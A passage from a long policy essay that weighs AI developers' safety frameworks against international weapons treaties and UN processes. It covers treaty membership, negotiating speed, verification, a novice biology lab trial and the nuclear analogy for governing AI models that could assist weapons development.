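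Export controls and bans on Chinese-owned customers openly discriminate by nationality. The classifiers in Anthropic's safety framework, by contrast, block the same question about a virus whether it comes from Boston or Nairobi, and scientists in both cities must apply for an exemption. This inconveniences both, but it treats them equally unless Anthropic grants exemptions more readily to Americans, which outsiders cannot easily check. The complaint about peaceful use is therefore strong against the US government and Anthropic's sales policy, but weaker against the company's biology threshold.

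The treaties also never entitled a country to a particular product. Companies that sell reactors choose their customers, and a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to accept inspections. A comparable bargain for AI would offer access in return for safeguards and let a scientist who is turned down appeal to someone other than the seller. No developer's framework offers such an appeal, and Chinese officials have not proposed one.

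### A few developers or nearly every state

A defender of company frameworks can reply that very few companies can build the most capable models, so covering those companies matters more than covering every state. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, five are American-owned, three are Chinese and one is French. Rules in the United States, China and the European Union would reach all nine, although more than 160 UN members would have had no say in them. A treaty joined by every country outside those three jurisdictions would reach only one of the nine in its home country, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

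The weapons treaties are not quite universal themselves. At the end of 2025 their membership stood as follows:

| Treaty | Members | States outside |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 | Eight, including Israel and Egypt |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191, or 190 without North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 | India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan |

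The membership totals are impressive, but they are a poor measure of how much of the danger each treaty covers. South Sudan's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes almost no difference to anyone's safety, but four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are also outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew.

The Seoul commitments have the same weakness on a smaller scale. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are missing from a list of signatories that includes IBM and Samsung. According to The Decoder, when the British and American testers tried Kimi K3, Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from helping to develop software exploits or assisting with offensive cyber operations.

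This reply refutes the claim that rules on AI models can work only if every state takes part. It doesn't show that voluntary company frameworks are enough, because only five of the nine developers that matter have published one. The other four would probably do so only if a government required it, and for three of them that would be the Chinese government.

Wide membership still matters in the later stages of making a weapon, and the case for universal participation is stronger for materials and people than for models. A country with no AI industry may have DNA suppliers, chemical plants, server farms or a poorly guarded laboratory. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the local police are better placed to stop him than the company that trained it. Resolution 1540 already requires every UN member, including those that have stayed out of the weapons treaties, to outlaw attempts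 by non-state actors to make or acquire such weapons.

An agreement between the United States and China along the lines Chan suggests would cover most of the strongest closed models and most of the strongest open-weight models, since the leading open-weight developers are largely Chinese. It would make people in Nairobi safer even if Kenya did not sign it. But it would not oblige either country to let laboratories in Nairobi use the companies' models.

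## Whether treaties are too slow for AI

Someone can accept the Chinese objections about accountability, legitimacy and universality and still doubt that states would act in time. Developers release models with new abilities every few months, whereas governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty and more years to ratify it. By the time the treaty binds anyone, the models its negotiators had in mind will be obsolete, and people may already be able to download models with the abilities it was meant to control. A government that waits for a treaty therefore leaves the problem to the companies, whatever it thinks of their rules.

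Supporters of the UN route concede much of this. When Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in July 2026, he warned that AI was moving faster than the world's institutions could respond, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao Xu and colleagues write that technology usually develops faster than the rules for it, and that by the time the harm is visible, society may depend on the technology too heavily to change course. They think a single, demanding global framework is out of reach in the short term, and they advise governments to start with dangers that cross borders, such as the misuse of models.

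### How fast models change

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A change of leader doesn't always mean a new danger, because the new model may be only slightly better at the same things.

But dangerous abilities have also appeared quickly. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would significantly help novices develop biological weapons. She also reports the criticism that people copy and adapt open-weight models faster than governments can negotiate agreements, so a risky ability may spread widely before anyone has assessed it.

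### Seventeen years for the Chemical Weapons Convention

The UN's disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980 and finished the text in September 1992. States began signing it in January 1993. The convention required 65 ratifications and then a 180-day wait, so it did not enter into force until April 1997.

On 20 March 1995, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Japan had signed the convention but not ratified it, and had no law specifically against making sarin. Its parliament passed one the following month. If the convention had been in force a few years earlier and Japan had joined, Japan would have needed such a law before the attack, and the police might have had grounds to act sooner. The attack is probably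 the best historical evidence for the view that treaties come too late, and it involved the kind of non-state actor that company frameworks are meant to stop.

Much of the delay came from the Cold War. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987, and until 1991 the United States wanted to keep a small stock of chemical weapons while it waited for other countries to join. The talks moved faster once both had changed their positions.

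### Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC took less than six years from Britain's first draft in 1969 to entry into force in 1975, partly because the negotiators left out inspections. Members have been trying to make up for the omission ever since.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a legally binding verification protocol that would require declarations and visits to laboratories. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a complete draft. In July the United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would endanger American biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching countries that cheated. In December the US delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed. Other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but it failed because of the American decision.

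On 16 December 2022, sixteen days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to try again. After about 20 years of standstill, they set up a working group to consider, among other things, what a verification mechanism might look like, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention* reported at the time. The group works by consensus and also has to design two new mechanisms, one for reviewing developments in science and technology and one for helping members with peaceful biology.

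Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the working group's ninth session in August 2026, beginning with CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), show why the work is slow. On the first day, delegations reopened passages they had already accepted in informal talks, until the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told everybody to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. On the second day, they found that "biannually" in earlier decisions could mean twice a year or every two years, and had to compare the translations.

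By the end of the session, delegations had still agreed on 93.5% of the draft report at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, nobody has to stand by any part of it unless members adopt the whole report. The group has one session left, five days in December 2026, before its report goes to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

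The agreed passages on verification mostly set out what further discussions might cover. If all goes well in December, members will have settled the agenda for talks about verification a quarter of a century after they had a draft protocol.

Meyer opened the August session by mentioning reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The proposed science mechanism could help members keep up with such work. Some members wanted it to report every year, while others wanted its reports considered only at the review conference, which meets every five years. If models continue to hold the lead for about seven weeks each, the lead will change some 37 times between review conferences.

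China says it wants to restart the multilateral negotiations on verification that the United States stopped. In his October 2025 statement, Shen asked the working group to discuss every aspect of a verification mechanism and lay "a solid foundation for the resumption of multilateral negotiations". In August 2026, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification passages. Russia and Iran had also objected to parts of the draft report in recent sessions. Judging by its public statements, China is not the government holding up verification.

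### Faster ways to bind states

Resolution 1540 took about seven months from proposal to adoption. In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to make states outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Over the following months, it emerged that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been privately trading nuclear technology, which made the danger from non-state actors much harder to deny. The five permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves and then opened it to the other ten members. At China's insistence, they removed a reference to intercepting suspicious shipments. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004 under its binding powers, so no parliament had to ratify it.

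Compliance took longer. The Council asked every government to report on its measures within six months, but two years later about a third of UN members had not done so. Countries that lacked trained customs officers or laboratory inspectors still lacked them after the Council voted. Compliance with a resolution on AI would be slow for similar reasons, although the few countries where the leading developers are based already have capable regulators.

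The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own faster procedure for technical changes. Members can amend, without ratification, the lists of chemicals they must declare and open to inspection. They first used this procedure after someone tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents not on the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, disagreed about which chemicals to add and made its own proposal. Members adopted versions of both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

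Even without a dispute, this procedure can take about 14 months, because it allows time for a technical evaluation, a recommendation, objections and national preparations. That is much faster than a new treaty, but still much longer than the average lag of four months that Epoch AI estimated between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not.

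Lu Chuanying would model an AI agreement on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as CFCs. His proposed safety convention would set minimum standards for reviewing open-weight models and for the transparency of algorithms. It would also provide for regular assessments and a fund to help countries comply.

The protocol's most important feature for speed, which Lu does not mention, is that members can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without each state ratifying the change. They decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that must include majorities of both developing and developed members. The new limit binds every member about six months later, including those that voted against it. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In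 1990 members replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

An AI treaty could work like the Montreal Protocol. States would agree once that the treaty covers help with biological and chemical weapons, and members could later vote to lower the capability threshold or require better safeguards. But the comparison is imperfect. A limited number of manufacturers made CFCs, officials could measure production in tonnes, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that they hoped to sell. Anthropic writes its thresholds for dangerous biology in prose, so members would have to agree on how to measure capability before they could tighten a threshold like these. AI developers also have no substitute to sell in place of a more capable model.

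### Delay from the treaty form and delay from disagreement

Governments may take a long time because a treaty needs signatures and ratifications, or because they want different things. The table roughly separates these two causes of delay by splitting each case at the date when the participants agreed on a text. The starting dates are debatable, since states had discussed most of these subjects before formal work began.

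| Measure | From first draft or formal talks to agreed text | From agreed text to legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | About 2½ years, 1969–71 | Just over 3 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12½ years, 1980–92 | Over 4½ years |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months, 1986–87 | 15 months |
| Resolution 1540 | 7 months, 2003–04 | None |
| Novichok agents added to the CWC lists | 13 months, 2018–19 | 6 months |
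| BWC verification protocol | More than 6 years, then abandoned in 2001 | Never |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 years of talks by 2026, no binding text | None so far |

The delay in the last column results from the legal form of a treaty. It ranges from 15 months to more than four and a half years for the three treaties, so even if governments agreed completely, an ordinary AI treaty would probably enter into force after open-weight models had caught up with the ability that prompted it. To that extent, the argument that treaties are too slow is sound. States can shorten this stage by requiring few ratifications, by applying a treaty provisionally, or by leaving the details to a procedure like Montreal's.

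Domestic law can be slow too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Legislators had added those rules during the negotiations. California's SB 53, however, took effect about a year after it was introduced. Companies are faster still, as Anthropic's revisions of its own policy show, though partly because they need nobody else's consent.

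In the longest cases, negotiators spent most of the time on disagreements and some on technical work, such as deciding how an inspector could examine a chemical plant without learning its trade secrets. The talks on autonomous weapons show how procedure can magnify the effect of a disagreement. They take place under a convention on conventional weapons, where any one of the 128 members can block a decision. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. In November the convention's members agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument and to leave its legal status open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

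WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. Meyer, one of the diplomats who had wanted full negotiations, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". He also chairs the BWC working group.

The supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors. The states that banned anti-personnel landmines did this, and took 14 months from the first call for a treaty to the signing ceremony in December 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on dangerous AI models could presumably be negotiated as quickly without the United States, but it would leave out the country where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based.

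The disagreement over AI is mainly with Washington. In September 2025 the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He repeated this at a summit in New Delhi the following February, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

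He said much the same at the Security Council in September 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that the United States supported international dialogue on new technologies but would not let it turn into a regulator. Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) adds that he told other governments to legislate for their own people, as Congress would for Americans. By contrast, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

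Better treaty procedures would not overcome this refusal. The Security Council could impose duties on every state in an afternoon, but the United States would veto them. The refusal also weakens the argument that treaties are too slow when American officials make it, because a government that blocks negotiations can't fairly cite their lack of progress as proof that treaties don't work.

American policy could change, as it has before. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. But ending American resistance would not guarantee a quick agreement. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks and without the United States, which was leaving the organisation. States can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines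 developed from them. They were still arguing over the annex in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Richer countries wanted anonymous access to genetic sequences, while poorer ones feared that they would hand over the data and get no vaccines in return. An AI treaty would probably cause a similar dispute over access to models.

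### What the UN route has achieved

Fudan researchers Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) assess the UN's work on AI in *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程*. As they define it, the UN's role as the "main channel" would be to connect the many separate efforts, align their standards and provide services that all countries can use. Their definition gives the UN no exclusive authority or strong power to regulate, so it is more modest than many readers of Chinese statements would expect. This makes the slowness of treaties a weaker objection to the UN's role than it first appears.

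The UN has done a good deal toward that aim. Jiang and Jiang count 53 UN bodies with 729 AI projects in a 2025 survey, 79% more projects than a year earlier, and more than 50 UN documents that set norms relevant to AI. Some of these norms have spread without anyone ratifying them. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, designed an assessment of countries' readiness for AI, which close to a hundred countries have completed, begun or planned. Tanzania drew on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics for its national strategy, and Colombia's constitutional court cited it in a ruling on judges' use of AI. Eight companies and industry bodies, including Microsoft and Lenovo, promised to follow the recommendation.

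The UN and its agencies can therefore spread a voluntary and fairly uncontroversial norm in a few years. Jiang and Jiang's examples of success are mostly about ethics, education and development, and none is about preventing a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

They openly acknowledge the UN's weaknesses. It has no single department in charge of AI, and its bodies duplicate one another's work. Most of its instruments are guidelines and voluntary promises, and it is unclear how far governments carry them out. Members work by consensus, so they tend to avoid sensitive subjects, and they kept military AI out of both the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Outside the UN, governments competing over the technology are tempted to relax their rules, the United States opposes central control, and smaller groups such as the G7 started earlier and coordinate more efficiently.

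Slow ratification is not on their list. For weapons of mass destruction, their most useful criticism is that the UN has no clear policy on how its existing binding treaties apply to AI. One example is how the BWC could keep AI out of the development of biological weapons. Members have adopted common understandings of the convention at earlier review conferences, so they could agree on an interpretation at the 2027 conference without negotiating or ratifying a new treaty. That would still require consensus, and the August session gives little reason to expect members to reach it easily.

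### What a late treaty could still do

A treaty can come years after a danger appears and still be worth having. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War, about eighty years before the CWC entered into force. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Some prohibitions also cover later inventions. The BWC, in force since 1975, applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already bans a weapon based on an AI-designed virus.

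Delay matters more when nobody can undo what happens in the meantime. Inspectors could watch treaty members burn or neutralise nerve agent that had been stored for decades, but they could not find and delete every copy of an open-weight model. A treaty that came into force in 2032 might bind every developer from then on. Governments would still have to rely on other obstacles, such as screening DNA orders and controlling chemical precursors, to hinder anyone using a model downloaded earlier to make a weapon.

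## Whether treaties are too general to govern a model

A critic of the UN route can argue that existing treaties hardly cover AI models, which makes the slowness of new ones matter more. Diplomats wrote the existing treaties about germs, chemicals and bombs, in language so broad that a developer could study every article and still not know whether to release a model.

To govern AI developers, a treaty would have to apply, directly or through national law, to a company whose model helps a non-state actor work toward a weapon. It would also have to require something specific of that company or its government. The BWC, the CWC and Resolution 1540 meet the first condition better than one might expect, but they require very little that is specific.

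### Articles I, III and IV of the Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the BWC commits each member never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or equipment designed to deliver them. An AI model is none of these things, so a government could train one itself without breaching Article I, even if the model could teach virology well.

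Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bars members from transferring the banned items to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance names only "any State, group of States or international organizations". Taken literally, this wording would let a government advise a lone poisoner. Hardly anyone reads it that way. The UN's disarmament office paraphrases the article as a ban on helping "anyone" in its guide to implementing the convention (UNODA, 2023). Members have also agreed at review conferences that the article covers recipients below the level of the state.

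Articles I and III bind governments. Article IV covers private companies indirectly, by requiring each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making or acquisition of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. No earlier arms treaty had directly required members to pass domestic laws. Because members must prevent these acts as well as prohibit them, a government that knew a model was guiding someone through making a pathogen, and did nothing, would struggle to show that it had complied.

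However, Article IV ties a state's duty to its territory. If a San Francisco company's model helps a man in Manila make a weapon, the Philippines clearly has to stop him, but it has no authority over the company. The United States has that authority, but Article IV does not clearly oblige it to prevent him from making the weapon there.

The article also does not specify what either government must do. UNODA concedes that there is "no agreed checklist" of necessary measures, and that the convention prescribes neither penalties nor the details of controls on transfers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares security agreements for lessons about AI, finds that the BWC depends mainly on members' commitments and exchanges of information, with no strong central authority. A government could therefore claim to comply with Article IV whether it made every developer test its models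 for biological risks or ignored AI.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore lawfully hold chlorine that would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb. The definition does not cover AI models, because the only equipment it includes is that "specifically designed" for use with chemical munitions.

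The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assistance is wider than the BWC's. In Article I, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, members promise never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. "Anyone" includes private individuals, and "in any way" presumably includes advice. Article VII, as reproduced by the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, obliges each member to forbid "natural and legal persons" on its territory, which can include companies, from doing anything the convention forbids a state to do. Together, the two articles require the United States to make it a crime for a company to help anybody make a chemical weapon.

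The convention therefore reaches AI developers through national law. How much this achieves depends on the word "assist", which the convention leaves undefined. American law punishes a person who "knowingly" assists. A developer that tests its model, adds safeguards and has never heard of the attacker has almost certainly committed no crime. A careless developer that skips the tests is probably safe too, because it knows even less about what its model can do. Such a law gives a company little reason to find out, whereas finding out is the main purpose of a company safety framework.

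### Resolution 1540 paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which bans states from supporting non-state actors, has little bearing on a private developer.

Under paragraph 2, states must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against any non-state actor who makes or acquires such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts to engage in these activities, "participate in them as an accomplice, assist or finance them". The Council defined a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities concerned. It had terrorists and smugglers in mind, but a private AI company whose model assisted them also seems to fit the definition. As with the CWC, each state decides what counts as assisting.

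Paragraph 3 could do more, because it is about prevention. It requires states to control "related materials", which include technology that someone could use to design or produce these weapons. A sufficiently capable model might fit that description, but the definition covers only technology that appears on a national control list or falls under a relevant treaty or arrangement. A government can add models to its list at any time. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

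Export controls also usually exempt information that is already public. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) quotes OpenAI's 2023 finding that a key risk of GPT-4 was its ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and explain it to non-experts. If that finding is right, the exemption would cover much of the help that made the model risky.

Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm, in the committee that oversees the resolution and elsewhere, that its mandate extends to AI. The text supports them, because paragraph 2 applies whatever tools an accomplice uses. An affirmation would also not need ratification. It would usefully establish that governments have to do something about models that help terrorists, but it would not give officials a test to run or a level of ability to look for. The Council also treated companies lightly in 2004. Paragraph 8(d)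 only "calls upon" states to develop ways of informing industry about its obligations.

### One release under both systems

Take a developer in California that finishes a new model in March, under a company safety framework much like Anthropic's.

In April its staff run the tests the framework specifies, at least in outline, including a trial comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. The weapons treaties don't require anyone to examine a model before its release. The developer also chooses which weapons to worry about most. Sofi observes that the leading companies have concentrated on pandemics and publish much less about whether their models could assist a chemical attack. The treaties are broader here, since the CWC covers every toxic chemical and Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

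Suppose novices who use the model do somewhat better on a harmless practice exercise than those who don't. The developer's capability threshold is whether the model can "significantly" help people with basic training, so its staff debate whether the improvement is significant. The result has no meaning under the treaties, because nobody has tried to make a weapon and a government could not point to any figure in the BWC that the model had exceeded.

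The chief executive can now postpone the release, and the framework may require him to, but no treaty body can postpone it. Sofi reports that the OPCW published a study of AI and the convention in March 2026 and wants developers to engage with it, but they are free to decline. The Security Council reserved the right to take further decisions in Resolution 1540, so it could in theory order a delay if the United States did not veto it. The US government is more likely to delay a release, and it did not need a weapons treaty to suspend Claude Fable 5.

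The developer adds safeguards and releases the model in May. In July a man in another country finds a way around them. The company's monitoring detects him after a few days. The company closes his account, fixes the weakness and calls the police, but it can do no more to him. The treaties then become important. His own country must have a law against attempting to make such a weapon, so the police need not wait until he succeeds. If the weapon is chemical, CWC members must also give each other legal assistance, which should help the police get the company's records from California.

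Had he downloaded an open-weight model, the Californian company would have seen nothing. The police could still arrest him, if they found him.

Treaties are therefore too general to govern the decision to release a model, but they are specific enough to apply to someone who sets out to poison people, because a criminal court can convict that person without a capability threshold.

### Why the drafters left out the detail

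A supporter of the treaties can reply that they have lasted because they are general. The BWC opened for signature in 1972, the year scientists first published an account of joining DNA from different organisms. Its drafters banned agents by purpose, so the ban covered genetically engineered agents without amendment. A ban on a list of 1972 techniques would soon have been outdated. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, when its framework was less than three years old.

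On this view, the treaty should state the prohibition, and national laws and technical standards should set the figures, as happens with nuclear safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't specify how much missing plutonium should cause alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set that figure at eight kilograms and could revise it without amending the treaty. Drafters can also write figures into a treaty when it regulates a physical quantity. Article II of the CWC, for instance, excludes certain plants from the definition of a weapons production facility if they can make less than a tonne of a chemical a year.

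A treaty written for AI might be just as general at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers who want states to ban AI far more capable than people. In its first article, each state promises not to develop such a system "by any means", and the verification arrangements come later. The drafters cite the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. The draft is about superintelligence rather than AI help with weapons, but it illustrates that a treaty can have both a sweeping first article and detailed rules.

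This is a good defence of how the treaties were written, but it only works if somebody writes the detailed rules. No international agency has done so for AI and biological weapons, and the global testing standard that China wants is for cyber risks. California leaves the thresholds to developers. The figure or description that decides whether a model is too dangerous is therefore in the developer's own policy, rather than in the treaty or national law.

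Another drawback of leaving the detail to national law is that courts may read a broad ban narrowly. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out the chemical weapons conviction of a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. Read literally, the American law implementing the CWC covered what she did, but the judges did not believe Congress had meant it to reach an ordinary local assault. They were probably right, but the case would be little help to a developer trying to work out what "assist" means.

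### What a laboratory trial found

The best public experiment on whether AI models help novices in a laboratory shows how uncertain tests like the developer's can be, although they look more precise than the treaties, a point that critics of the UN route emphasize.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models' strong results on written biology tests translate into useful help for beginners doing laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. The researchers recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet without AI models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the kind of work involved in producing a virus. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had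 been in which group, so they could not choose a measure afterwards to suit the results.

The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance.

Nearly everybody failed, so the trial can't show much about what helps people succeed, and it doesn't establish that the models were useless. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning the model hindered people, to 2.62.

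The trial should lower confidence in written tests, because a model that beats experts on them was of modest use in the laboratory. It offers little reassurance about the models of autumn 2026, which are considerably stronger. A better trial would need current models and either more participants or easier tasks, and it would take time. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time they published it the following February. The most informative kind of test is therefore slow too, which is what critics dislike about treaties.

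If states had agreed on a treaty with a precise threshold in 2025, they could have committed every member to the wrong measure until the members agreed to change it. The leading models would have been well over a threshold based on written tests, but the same models would have passed as harmless if the threshold had required novices to complete the whole sequence in a laboratory. The developers who added safeguards that year as a precaution were responding reasonably to this conflicting evidence.

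Model testing is not yet an exact science, so critics can't fairly treat it as one when they object that treaties are vague. This weakens the case against general treaties but doesn't refute it, because a developer with doubtful evidence still has to decide whether to release its model, and a framework at least requires it to collect that evidence.

### The nuclear comparison

Some people who want states to fill in the detail use the nuclear system as a model. In 2023, Guterres called for an international AI regulator resembling the IAEA. In a Guangming Daily article of September 2026, Liao Fan suggested that countries explore cooperation inspired by nuclear non-proliferation to monitor the misuse of AI and share information about it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026).

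The outlet's headline, that Beijing is demanding UN controls, also overstates the proposal considerably. Liao is a scholar at a state academy, not an official, and the mechanisms he proposes would gather reports of misuse. By this account, he did not ask for inspectors at AI companies or limits on what their models can do.

Other Chinese scholars think the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is itself misleading. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that people liken AI to nuclear technology because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that this does not make the two alike. Governments could control nuclear weapons by controlling the large plants and scarce materials, such as uranium and plutonium, needed to make them. AI instead depends on algorithms,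 data and computing power, and much of its progress comes from people sharing their work openly.

They also distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, because a government could be hiding material. With AI, they write, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" (共同无知), since neither can predict what the dangers will be or where they will appear. This goes too far for weapons of mass destruction, because everybody knows that the danger is a model helping someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent. But they are right in the narrower sense that nobody knows exactly how much a given model helps, as the laboratory trial confirmed.

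Su and Jia's second complaint, a political one, is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons casts China and the United States as Cold War rivals and leaves out everyone else. The comparison may also remind poorer countries of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty shut out latecomers, which could encourage them to rush ahead with AI before new rules are in place. Su and Jia would rather compare AI with electricity or the internet, or its regulation with food safety. Food safety is a reasonable model because inspectors rely heavily on checking how a company works, without testing every meal.

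### Counting plutonium and counting models

An inspector at a nuclear plant can weigh the plutonium, measure its radiation and compare the results with the plant's records. If eight kilograms are missing, someone has to explain why. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material since the last visit. Plutonium can't be in two places at once, and making more takes a reactor.

A model is a set of files that can be copied without changing the originals, so a developer could declare ten copies and keep an eleventh without anything missing from its records. An inspector also can't tell from the files what the model can do. She has to run it and ask it questions, and if she questions it poorly, she may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. Even if she is satisfied, the developer can retrain the model the following week. She would also need to confirm that the model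 she tested is the one customers use, and the company would worry about giving her access to files that are valuable to a thief or a rival.

Pan and Cheng argue that verification is close to hopeless for open-weight models, because nobody can check what people do with a model on their own hardware. They add that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models and could not update its guidance as fast as the models change. In the Brookings collection on non-state actors, Michael O'Hanlon compares AI with biology instead. He writes that laboratories and computers both lack the large, distinctive physical presence that makes arms control easier, and that the BWC has not achieved verification either. That is a discouraging precedent for UN verification of AI models.

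Training a model is easier to monitor than its use, because developers train the strongest models on many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count, in data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. Su and Jia come close to recommending such monitoring when they write that controls should apply to the components through which AI spreads, not to its final form. Yet they condemn the American export rule of January 2025, which restricted both chips and model files, as a Cold War blockade, and cite the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that such blockades fail. The two positions would be compatible if an international body counted every country's chips, including America's. Even then, inspectors would learn only who could be training a powerful model, not whether the model would help a poisoner. As training methods improve, developers also need fewer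 chips to reach a given level of ability.

Several proposals avoid the need to inspect a model. Pan and Cheng would tax developers according to how much their products could contribute to the spread of these weapons, much as governments tax carbon, and let them reduce the bill by helping to prevent proliferation. This would give companies a reason to add safeguards, but officials would have to measure each product's potential contribution, which nobody can yet do reliably. Sofi would require developers to submit their weapons-related evaluations to an expert outside body. That seems more practical, because the body could question a company's methods and demand better ones without having to settle on a single number beforehand. The OPCW could take on this role first, since its staff already know the chemistry.

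The objections to the nuclear comparison apply less to Liao's suggestion than its headline implies, because sharing reports of misuse doesn't involve counting anything. The IAEA runs a database to which more than 140 governments voluntarily report lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material, and something similar for AI would need no new treaty. But governments would have difficulty finding out what to report. Police learn of a stolen radioactive source from the hospital or factory that lost it, whereas usually only the developer sees an attempt to misuse AI. Governments would therefore depend on companies to monitor their users and pass on what they found. If the attacker runs the model on their own computer, there may be nobody to report the misuse.

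## Whether China's own practice fits its objections

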